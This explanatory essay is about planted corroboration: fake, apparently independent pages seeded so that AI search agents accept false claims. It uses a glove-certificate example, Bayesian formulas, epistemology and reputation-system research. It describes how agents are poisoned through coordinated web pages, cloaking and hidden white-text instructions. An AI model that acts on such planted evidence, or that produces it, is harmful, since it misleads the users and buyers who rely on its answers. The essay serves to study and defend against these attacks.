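# Planted corroboration and how AI agents should judge whether sources are independent

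## What planted corroboration is

Planted corroboration is a deception aimed at people and machines that check what they read. Someone who wants a false statement to be believed creates several pieces of evidence in advance, makes them appear to come from different sources, and puts them where a checker will look. The trick is much older than the web, but people now also use it against search agents, which are language models that search, read the results, and then write an answer or act on what they found.

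Suppose a supplier of examination gloves falsely claims on its website to hold a certificate for its quality controls. It also writes three other pages that repeat the claim: an article in a trade publication, a review presented as a customer's, and an entry in a business directory. A clinic tells its purchasing agent to order gloves, provided that the supplier holds this certificate. The agent finds the claim on the supplier's website, searches for confirmation, and finds the other three pages. Because all four agree, it places the order.

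The *claim* is the statement the agent has to check, here that the supplier holds the certificate. Each of the four pages is a *report* of that claim. A *source* is the person or organisation that appears to be responsible for a report, so the agent sees four sources: a manufacturer, a journalist, a customer and a directory publisher. The *origin* is the observation, document or invention from which a report ultimately derives. All four reports have the same origin, the supplier's invention, but the agent treated the four sources as four origins. Sources are *independent* if they gathered their information separately, so that an error or lie in one does not cause the same error or lie in another. *Corroboration* is agreement between reports that raises the probability that the claim is true.

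Researchers who build and grade search agents have arrived at much the same distinction. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a grader trace each cited page to its "evidence root" and ignore how many outlets appear. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the name "false corroboration" for the mistake of treating several paraphrases of one upstream document as a consensus, and gives a formal test for avoiding it. Draw an arrow from every record to whatever someone derived from it, then follow the arrows backwards from a report until nothing lies behind. The end points that the agent's policy accepts as legitimate are the report's roots. Two reports *u* and *v*, with root sets $R_u$ and $R_v$, count as independent only if

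$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_v \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing .$$

The first two conditions matter as much as the third, because they mean that a report with no traceable root corroborates nothing. No pair of the glove pages would pass the test. But the purchasing agent can't apply it, because the agent has only the four pages and not the arrows.

### How the deception works

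The supplier begins by foreseeing the check. Buyers will ask about certification, so the supplier works out what they are likely to search for and what sort of page would satisfy them. Then it creates the sources, each with its own name, format and tone of voice. (Commercial operations already do this at scale: Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a paid network whose accounts pose as news outlets or experts and whose articles take the form of answers to buyers' questions.)

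Next, the agent has to find the pages. The supplier can put them on platforms that search engines favour, or link them so that one leads to the rest. *EcoGEO* (2026) tested linked pages with fictional products, using an entry page linked to up to six supporting pages.

After that the supplier does nothing. No page has to claim to be independent of the others, because the agent will infer this itself. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a benchmark to test this step. They kept one false claim about an invented brand fixed and changed only its presentation, from a bare assertion in a personal post, to a mention in a plausible buying guide, to a page with ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The most elaborate version is no truer than the first, but it gives the agent more to find when it looks for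 support.

Attackers plant several pages because a single one tends to get lost when an agent searches repeatedly and compares what it finds. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a review of 34 studies, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe cross-checking as the most natural defence for such agents and therefore a target itself. They call the result the "corroboration trap".

### Copies, rewrites, chains and collusion

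The four glove pages could be related in several ways, and the differences decide what an agent could notice.

If the directory entry reproduces two sentences from the supplier's site word for word, it is a *copy*, which a simple text comparison will reveal. If the trade article gives the same certificate number and date in fresh prose, it is a *rewrite*, which text comparison may miss, although it adds no more evidence than the copy. The wording can also change how persuasive the repetition is. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked language models to judge invented news. Gemini Pro accepted false claims more readily from three differently worded reports than from three identical ones, while the smaller Llama 3.2 accepted them more readily from the identical reports.

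In a *citation chain*, the reports refer to one another. The customer on the review page cites the trade article, which cites the supplier. *LaunderBench* (2026) uses the legal term "testimony" for a claim from a source that directly established the fact, and "hearsay" for one that has passed through at least one intermediary that did not. "X told me" could be either, so an agent has to find out how X knew. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compare citation chains, which leave visible links, with what they call synthetic consensus, in which an attacker's institutional page, news item and forum post all support the same claim but never mention each other.

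*Collusion* is even harder to detect. Suppose a glove distributor, a real company with its own staff, agrees with the supplier to state that it has inspected the certificate. The two companies' statements are not independent, because both come from the same lie. But they have no document in common, so a graph of documents would show two separate roots unless someone had recorded the agreement. Any method that compares texts or follows links will miss an unrecorded agreement like this.

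False agreement often arises without anyone intending to deceive. In what is usually called circular reporting, one piece of information reaches a reader by several routes and so seems to have several sources. In 2009 an editor put the wrong release year, 1991, into the Wikipedia article on a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Because the BBC usually counts as reliable, its article made the error hard to remove, even though people who contacted primary sources kept being told that the year was 1989.

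Deliberate and honest repetition can also mix. In the early 2000s, intelligence agencies passed on a story from forged documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger, which made it look as if many sources had found the same thing. The glove supplier could get the same effect from a trade magazine that prints press releases without checking them.

Whether the repeaters were honest makes no difference to the probability of the claim, because their reports all have the same origin. It does affect how easily that shared origin can be detected. An honest repeater has no reason to hide where a story came from and will often say so if asked. A planter chooses names, dates and wording to make the reports pass a check for independence, and can produce as many reports as the budget allows.

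### Why filters for hidden commands miss it

Much of the security work on agents concerns a different attack, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something its user did not request. A crude example would be an instruction to approve the purchase, written in white text on the supplier's page. Developers can train models to ignore such commands, or screen incoming pages for them.

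Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker doesn't need to give an agent commands. The paper classifies attacks by whether the attacker addresses the model directly or leaves material for it to find, and by whether that material consists of instructions or data. An "attack by content" uses false or misleading data that the agent finds for itself. Schlichtkrull compares two versions of an airline ticket offer. In one, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the other, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter could catch the instruction in the first. The second could be a bargain or a fraud, depending on whether the seller pays the refund, and the agent can't determine that from the offer alone.

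In the glove example, too, a sentence giving a certificate number looks the same on an honest supplier's page and on a dishonest one's. Luo and colleagues add that separating instructions from data cannot help much when the agent's whole job is to draw conclusions from data. OpenAI came to a similar view. Its staff found that the most effective real prompt injections had come to resemble social engineering, so that screening them out becomes as hard as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context". The company therefore emphasizes limiting the damage, for instance by asking users to confirm before an agent sends sensitive information to a third party. That approach is sound, but it offers less protection when the harmful act is the one the user requested, as with the clinic's request for gloves.

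Schlichtkrull proposes that agents fact-check. The paper sets out five steps, taken from research on automated fact-checking: choose which claims are worth checking, retrieve outside evidence, judge the trustworthiness of the sources, decide whether to believe the claim, and explain the decision to the user. To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a dubious document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. Every model included most of the documents without help, and far fewer when it also received a refutation or a critical note on the source.

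The case against relying on filters seems to me-free of any serious gap; the case for the remedy is weaker.

The models in this test were given the refutations, so the result shows that they use good counter-evidence when they have it, but not whether they would have found any themselves. An agent looking for evidence about the gloves has to search the same web where the supplier has been publishing. Schlichtkrull concedes that attackers might also plant material in the evidence sources, and that the best fact-checking systems at the time reached the right verdict on only 60–65% of real-world claims. Defending against planted corroboration therefore depends mostly on the third step, judging the sources.

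### What the attacker controls

Most research assumes an attacker with modest powers. In 23 of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, the attacker can publish web pages but cannot control search rankings. In three, the attacker can edit pages that other people run, such as forum threads, and in two, the attacker can insert entries into the search results themselves. The glove supplier is the first kind of attacker, or the second if the directory lets anyone edit an entry.

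Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the search engine's ranking algorithm, does not control established sites such as government and university domains, and cannot see the agent's prompt, reasoning or memory. They also assume that at least one planted page turns up for every query in the targeted group. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, regard getting planted text retrieved as the hard part, and have their attacker add a few words to forum or Wikipedia pages that search engines already return, whereas Chen and colleagues put Wikipedia out of the attacker's reach. Luo and colleagues warn that success rates are not comparable across studies unless researchers report such assumptions.

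Publishing itself takes little effort or money. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary accounts and normal posting tools. They examined 22 publishing platforms connected to sites that AI search services cite, and found low or medium barriers to both registration and posting on 15 of them. They also paid a vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had made up, and got 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes.

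The glove supplier does not control the body that issues the certificates or that body's register. An agent that consulted the issuer directly, at an address it had not taken from the supplier's pages, would get an answer the supplier had not influenced.

### Why agents are exposed

Agents see only a small part of the web. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), search engines built for language models typically return fewer than 30 results per query, often from a handful of domains. Even fewer are cited in the answer. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 6.5 citations per question on Qwen and 14.5 on Doubao, while Grok averaged 52, far more than the other platforms. If all four glove pages were cited, they could make up more than half of a typical Qwen answer's citations, and there may be few honest pages about one small supplier's paperwork to compete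 with them.

Agents also don't open everything they find. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a results page with documents supporting a right and a wrong answer, and varied which came first. Claude Opus 5 didn't open the document supporting the right answer in 142 of 200 cases, and it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of those. When it did open that document, it never adopted the wrong answer. But GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 cases and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them, so reading more does not reliably prevent this error.

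An attacker can also predict some of the pages these agents will retrieve. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody can know an agent's exact queries in advance, because the agent composes them as it goes. But across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, the same forum threads and encyclopedia entries kept recurring, and one open research agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker can find such pages by running searches on the topic and noting which results repeat. Prediction is even easier for the glove supplier, since any query about its certificate will probably contain its name.

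Finally, there may be no one checking the pages before a decision is made. Chen and colleagues observe that users of search agents rely on the agent's judgement and no longer go through the raw results. A long research report can have dozens of citations, so a reader is unlikely to check any particular one. Luo and colleagues note that recent products connect research to actions such as sending emails and filling in forms. Even a reader who opens a citation may not see what the agent read, because a web server can recognise an agent's requests and send it a different page, a technique called cloaking. None of the 34 studies had specifically examined this technique.

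## How much agreement between sources should count

The purchasing agent in the glove example placed the order after finding four pages that agreed. Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely four agreeing pages would have been if the supplier had no certificate. The *likelihood ratio* quantifies this by dividing the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

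Suppose a trade journalist would report the certificate with probability 0.9 if it existed and with probability 0.1 if it did not. The article then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. To use it, the agent needs a starting probability for the claim, called a prior. Take 20%, which as odds is 1 to 4, or 0.25. The ratio multiplies the odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})} .$$

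The article raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however confident its tone, and a report with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

When several sources are independent, their ratios multiply. Three sources like the journalist have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which takes the 20% prior to 99.5%, and a fourth brings the ratio to 6,561. (Whether people and language models really reason this way is a matter for experiment.)

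The journalist and the customer are independent sources if, once the agent knows whether the certificate exists, learning what the journalist wrote tells it nothing more about what the customer will write. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, distinguishes this from the similar-sounding condition that one witness's statement doesn't help predict what the next will say. Honest witnesses who have never met fail that second condition because they respond to the same facts and so tend to agree. An agent therefore can't infer from frequent agreement alone that two sources are connected.

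### Sources that share an error

Most sources are only partly independent. Two market analysts, for example, may do separate work but rely on the same industry statistics. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of sources whose numerical estimates have correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

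The size of that smaller number follows from a short calculation. Let each of *k* estimates have error variance *v*, and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The average of the *k* estimates then has error variance $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. An average of *m* independent estimates has error variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} .$$

Ten sources with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth 2, because the equivalent number of independent sources, *m*, only approaches 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each added source can drop very quickly.

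The formula is exact when the errors follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and the same known correlation for every pair. The glove pages give yes-or-no answers, so applying the discount to them is an approximation. An agent might raise 9 to the power of 1.8 instead of 10, which gives a ratio of about 54 rather than the 3.5 billion that naive multiplication gives.

But this formula doesn't account for planting. Its *m* never falls below 1, so ten connected sources are always worth at least as much as one ordinary source. This is fair for the analysts, whose shared statistics may be off in either direction, but planted reports agree because the claim is false and someone wants it believed. A single average correlation also lumps the many claims for which nobody has planted anything together with the few for which one party controls every source the agent will find.

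### The ceiling that planting imposes

Those situations need separate terms. Suppose that for a fraction *s* of false claims, someone has seeded the web so that every source the agent consults confirms the claim. For the other false claims, each source errs separately with probability *e*. If a claim is true, each source confirms it with probability *t*. All *n* sources then agree on a true claim with probability $t^n$, and on a false one with probability $s+(1-s)e^n$, so their agreement has the likelihood ratio

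$$L_n = \frac{t^n}{s+(1-s)e^n} .$$

The results below use *t* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1 as before, a 20% prior, and planting behind 5% of false claims.

| Agreeing sources | Ratio, all independent | Probability of the claim | Ratio, 5% of false claims seeded | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 69% | 6.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 81 | 95% | 13.6 | 77% |
| 3 | 729 | 99.5% | 14.3 | 78% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 99.9% | 13.1 | 77% |
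| 10 | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% | 7.0 | 64% |

After three sources agree, an agent that ignores planting estimates its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 180, when the actual chance is more than 1 in 5. The second source is still valuable because it makes an isolated mistake much less likely. After that, isolated mistakes add very little to the denominator, which is mostly *s*, and more pages cannot reduce *s*. Since $t^n$ is at most 1, the ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, or 20 in this example. Raising the probability from 20% to 95% requires a ratio of 76. With these values of *t* and *e*, agreement alone could achieve that only if *s* were below about 0.86%.

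The ratio eventually falls because honest sources sometimes fail to confirm even a true claim. Ten honest sources would all confirm a true claim only 35% of the time, while ten planted sources always agree. Once 29 sources agree, the ratio is below 1, so their unanimity is evidence against the claim.

The shape of the result is more reliable than the exact values, because nobody has measured *s*. It must vary with how profitable the lie would be and how much the planting costs, though Liu and colleagues' $14 promotion suggests that cost is not much of an obstacle. If half of all false certificate claims came with planted support, three agreeing pages would have a ratio of 1.5 and would raise the 20% only to 27%. The formula also applies only if the agent consulted *n* sources and got the same answer from all of them. An agent that keeps searching until three pages agree, and ignores the pages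 that didn't address the claim, has weaker evidence than the table indicates.

The assumption that nobody seeds true claims is more doubtful, because honest suppliers also issue press releases and ask customers for reviews. If a fraction *r* of true claims has the same complete support, the numerator becomes $r+(1-r)t^n$, and as the number of sources grows, the ratio approaches *r*/*s* instead of zero. With *r* at 50% and *s* at 5%, the ratio is 17 for three sources and about 10 for a very large number. The weight of unanimity then depends mostly on whether honest suppliers promote themselves more thoroughly than dishonest ones do.

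### Suspicious unanimity

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same rise and fall in systems that nobody was attacking, by adding a rare hidden failure to otherwise ordinary evidence. Their main example is a police line-up. Based on an experiment with staged crimes, they gave each witness a 52% chance of picking the suspect if the suspect was guilty and a 13% chance if the suspect was innocent. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

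With a 50% prior, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Bias in this model affects guilty and innocent suspects alike, so after a very long run of agreement the probability falls back to the prior but not below it. It can fall below the prior if someone plants corroboration only for false claims.

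Their example from cryptography is a closer match, since it includes an adversary. Some security systems have to check that a number is prime. One run of a standard test wrongly passes a non-prime number with probability at most 1/4, so *k* runs should all be fooled with probability at most $4^{-k}$. But a stray memory error, with probability $p_f$, could make the computer pass every number it is given. For a number that an attacker has chosen to be as hard to detect as possible, the chance of acceptance is

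$$4^{-k}(1-p_f)+p_f .$$

This is the denominator of the planting formula, with *e* = 1/4 and *s* = $p_f$. More runs can't bring it below $p_f$. Gunn and colleagues estimated that after a month in ordinary memory, $p_f$ would be over $2^{80}$ times higher than the intended risk. They propose error-correcting memory, which reduces $p_f$.

They also give a legal precedent for distrusting unanimity. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, normally tried capital cases with 23 judges. It convicted a defendant on 13 to 22 votes but acquitted if all 23 voted to condemn. In their model this rule greatly reduces false convictions, although they caution that the judges talked to each other and so were not fully independent.

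An agent could copy this rule and treat a lack of dissent as a warning. In the planting formula, three confirmations and one denial have a ratio of 85, compared with 13.1 for four confirmations, because a denial would mean that nobody had seeded all the sources. The rule works against accidents and against planters who don't know about it, but a glove supplier who does can get around it by adding one review that doubts the certificate.

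### When agreement between witnesses corroborates

Philosophers have long debated this problem using the example of courtroom witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, because each could have told so many different false ones. He compared such agreement to drawing the single white marble from a large lot several times in a row. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, examined a consequence they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a more plausible one.

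If all four glove pages give the same eight-digit certificate number, that rules out only coincidence, because four people inventing numbers separately would almost never match. In the planting formula, an unguessable detail drives *e* to zero but leaves *s* unchanged, so the ratio for three agreeing sources rises only from 14.3 to 14.6. Lewis was aware of this exception, and Olsson reports that he thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

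Lewis set a second condition, that each witness must have at least a little credibility alone. Laurence BonJour disagreed, holding that independent witnesses with no individual credibility could still establish a story by agreeing on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer and then Olsson showed that this is impossible if independence has its usual probabilistic meaning. A witness with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. Huemer later withdrew his own argument and proposed different definitions of independence and credibility, under which BonJour's position is at least consistent. On the usual definitions, though, agreement adds support only if the witnesses already have some credibility individually. A page that anyone could have posted, by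 a writer who shows no sign of having examined anything, has a ratio close to 1, and ten such pages together still provide little support.

Corroboration weakens gradually as sources become more dependent on each other. Olsson argues that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens corroboration without cancelling it. Alvin Goldman showed in 2001 that a witness who merely copies another adds nothing.

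Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together can show in general how probable they are, even when the witnesses are independent and equally credible. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of stories, each made of three statements, whose order of probability reverses as the witnesses' reliability changes. Whichever story a measure rates as more coherent, it is the less probable of the two at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar conclusion for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing, using a proof that also lets incoming reports change the estimate of the witnesses' reliability. How best to model that reliability is unsettled. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021) compare Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 model with one that Olsson published in 2011, and find that they differ subtly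 in their assumptions and behaviour.

These theorems are consistent with coherence being a useful guide most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually went with higher probability, for almost all the established measures of coherence. I find that reassuring for ordinary inquiry but much less so for a purchasing agent, because an attacker can choose the case and will pick one where higher coherence doesn't go with higher probability.

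### More readers of the same evidence

Another approach is to have more people, or more copies of a model, examine the evidence. The classical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror decides independently and has a better than even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence in court, rather than each receiving a separate signal from the world. In their model, the facts produce one body of evidence, and the votes depend on the facts only through that evidence. A competent juror is one who is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. But the evidence can mislead even an ideal observer, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair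 to the crime scene.

Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each juror reads it as the ideal observer would 70% of the time. One juror is then right 66% of the time, and a very large jury about 90% of the time. Depending on how much certainty is legally required, no jury of any size may be able to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

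The clinic would face the same limit if it asked ten agents to read the four glove pages and vote. The majority vote would be a good guide to what a careful reader should conclude from those pages, but the supplier wrote all of them.

### Why the reports don't reveal their origin

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, brings these ideas together for systems of AI agents. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one party's use of several identities that appear to be separate. Bara extends the term from identities to evidence. Let Θ be the unknown fact, *R* the reports an agent already has, and *Z* a new report. The new report is an "epistemic Sybil" if

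$$I(\Theta ; Z \mid R) = 0 ,$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, someone who has already taken *R* into account learns nothing more about the fact from *Z*. The definition ignores wording, authorship and intent, so an honest summary can be an epistemic Sybil as easily as a planted review.

A first result, which Bara calls "no-minting", follows from a standard theorem of information theory. If a set of reports *Y* derives entirely from evidence *E*, then $I(\Theta;Y) \le I(\Theta;E)$. Summarising, translating or debating a document can bring out what it contains, but can't add information about the world that was never in it. (A language model may add something from its training, in which case the report no longer derives from *E* alone.)

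Suppose a yes-or-no question has even prior odds, and two reports both answer yes, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The probability of yes is 84.5% if the sources are independent, but only 70% if the second report is a copy of the first. An agent that judges only by the reports can't distinguish these cases, so it must assign the same probability in both. The best compromise is halfway between the two figures, which is wrong by about 7 percentage points in either case.

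This simple proof rules out any method that uses content alone and is right in every case. Text comparison can still be useful, since Bara accepts that similarity can be a statistical clue to a shared origin, and copy-detection algorithms use that clue.

Shared origin doesn't make every further report worthless, either. Several people reading the same difficult document may each correct some of the others' misreadings. In Bara's model the document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². The precision of *m* readings combined, meaning one over their error variance, is

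$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+\nu^2/m} ,$$

which rises towards 1/σ² and stops there, because no amount of rereading removes the document's own error. Under these Gaussian assumptions the result matches the discount for shared error exactly, with ρ equal to σ²/(σ²+ν²). If the readers also tend to make the same mistakes, with correlation γ, the ceiling drops to 1/(σ²+γν²). Copies of one language model are obvious candidates for that.

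Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their quarterly revenue from three figures. Each memo deviated somewhat from the company's true revenue. One method of combining the estimates treated them all as independent, while another accounted for which ones came from the same memo. Both gave a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

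With one estimate per company, the naive method's range contained the truth in 94.0% of cases. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26.3%, because the range kept narrowing without getting much closer to the truth. The method that took the estimates' origins into account stayed between 85% and 94%. Bara then kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied how many separate memos they came from. The naive range contained the truth 40% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16, the same as the other method. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared origin, not the number of estimates.

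The model's reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. With this figure and Bara's other estimates, the formula implies that an unlimited number of readings of one memo would be worth only about 1.2 independent reports, compared with 3 if the errors were uncorrelated. Correcting for the correlation brought coverage back to between 94% and 95.3%, although Bara decided to try this correction only after seeing the simpler one fall short.

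A final experiment tested whether a program could tell from the text which reports shared an origin. Bara gave it four reports at a time, based either on one memo or on four, and separately varied the wording of the explanations that came with the estimates. The program grouped similar explanations and counted the groups. Changing the wording raised the count by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

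These experiments used one small model, one kind of document and deliberately artificial rewording, and Bara does not suggest that every text-based method would do so badly. The experiments also did not include anyone trying to deceive the program, as someone planting pages would, and that person could reword the pages with almost no effort.

### What an agent has to find out

An agent can't determine where reports came from using the reports alone, so it needs information about how they were produced, such as whether the journalist saw the certificate or took the supplier's word for it, and who pays for the directory. Bara calls such facts side information and distinguishes several levels of it, from a list of each report's origins, through a full record of what derived from what, to a model of how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. An agent that knows two reports share an origin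 still needs some idea of how much the second one adds.

Even a complete list of origins has limits. Two separate datasets may have the same flaw, people who want to look independent can lie about where they got their information, and an attacker can invent origins as well as reports. Bara states that separate origins offer no protection unless something restricts who can create them.

The most valuable evidence is therefore what the claimant could not have produced or influenced. Suppose the issuer's register shows a certificate 95% of the time when one exists and 1% of the time when it doesn't, whatever the supplier has posted elsewhere. An entry then has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the probability from 78% to 99.7% when added to the three agreeing pages, or from the 20% prior to 96% without them. If the agent has read the three pages and the register has no entry, the probability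 falls from 78% to 15%, below the prior. These figures assume the agent has reached the real register. An entry in a fake register built by the supplier would be worth no more than another planted page.

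## What reputation systems can and cannot show

An agent that can't tell whether four pages share an origin may look instead at who published them. Publishers with good records, such as a trade magazine that has long been accurate or a supplier with hundreds of satisfied customers, seem to deserve more belief than unknown ones. A reputation system turns such records into scores.

One simple way is to count a supplier's good ratings *g* and bad ratings *b*, and to estimate the chance that the next transaction will go well as

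$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2} .$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a supplier's next order will go well from its past ratings, starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. A supplier with 98 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores 97%, while one with three good ratings and no bad ones scores 80%. The rule assumes that each rating reflects a different customer's experience and that the next order is similar to the earlier ones. A dishonest supplier can therefore write the ratings itself, or serve customers well until an order is worth cheating on.

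### One party with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named that attack and showed how hard it is to prevent. The paper considers computers that know each other only through messages, with no authority to certify their identities. It assumes that every message arrives, which makes the network more reliable than the real internet. A computer in this network can check that two newcomers are different machines in two ways. It can give them work that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles within a time limit, or it can accept newcomers that other machines vouch for.

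Puzzles fail to show that identities belong to separate machines because some machines have more computing power than others. A machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest one can pass as ten machines. If the puzzles aren't all given at the same time, it can solve them one after another and collect any number of identities.

Vouching also fails, because if a newcomer needs *q* accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* of them can vouch for any number of others. If the honest machines are poorly coordinated, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q* machines at a different time. With 1,000 honest machines and *q* = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

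Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of all of them, and a rule that each identity be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. None of these conditions is realistic on a large network. A review site that asks only for an email address doesn't test its users' resources at all, even with a computational puzzle.

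### Scores that start from someone trusted

A reputation function takes a graph of who has rated whom and gives every participant a score. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the participants does not change their scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can resist Sybil identities, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score. An attacker can copy the entire graph using invented participants. The copy of the most trusted participant then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the function has to give both the same score.

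An observer can break this tie by measuring trust from a participant it already has reason to believe. Suppose the clinic from the glove example trusts a hospital and a laboratory, which have rated two suppliers. Each link in the graph has a capacity, which is the most trust that can pass along it.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Clinic to hospital | 3 |
| Clinic to laboratory | 2 |
| Hospital to honest supplier | 3 |
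| Laboratory to honest supplier | 2 |
| Hospital to dishonest supplier | 1 |
| Dishonest supplier to each of ten fake raters | 5 |
| Each of ten fake raters to dishonest supplier | 5 |

If a supplier's score is the sum of its ratings, the dishonest supplier gets 51 and the honest one gets 5. If the score is instead the *maximum flow*, meaning the most trust that can travel from the clinic to the supplier without exceeding any link's capacity, the honest supplier still gets 5 but the dishonest one gets 1. Trust can reach the fake raters only through the hospital's single link, so even ten thousand of them couldn't raise the dishonest supplier's score by passing trust among themselves.

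The supplier would do better to win over the laboratory. If the laboratory added a link of capacity 2, the score would rise to 3. How well this kind of score protects the clinic therefore depends on how well the hospital and the laboratory choose whom to rate. It also gives zero to an honest supplier that nobody in the clinic's circle has dealt with, which is a false rejection. Cheng and Friedman's results apply to a fixed graph, so they don't cover a supplier whose conduct changes after it has earned its links.

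### What a new name should cost

A supplier with a bad score can also drop its name and start again. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which many players meet repeatedly at random. Players have finite lives, can change identity whenever they like, and occasionally make mistakes.

Since a cheater can return as a newcomer, the other players can't punish cheating more harshly than they treat newcomers. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under these assumptions, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one.

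If a supplier can make $5,000 by cheating once and then changing its name, a new name has to cost about $5,000 in lost or badly paid business to deter this. An honest new supplier loses the same amount. Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which would let players trust newcomers immediately but would keep out those who expect to earn little. Another option is a free identity that nobody can replace, but this requires an authority to make sure that no one gets two, and Douceur's network had no such authority.

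### Bought reviews and stars

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got a refund. The reviewers were real people who had made real purchases, so a check for invented accounts would have missed them.

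Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The researchers infer that most of the products were poor, which suggests that real customers eventually correct a score. But an agent that reads the score before then gets the inflated figure. The sample includes only sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook, so it can't show how common the practice is across Amazon.

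On GitHub, where programmers publish software, users can give a project a star, and many developers check the star count before adopting its code. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024, revised 2026), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. They also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30-day periods, as accounts run by a seller of stars would when filling orders.

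The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Merchants' accounts also star innocent projects as camouflage, so the researchers kept only projects with a sudden spike in suspected fake stars. That left 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign. In July 2024, the worst month, these made up 16.66% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars.

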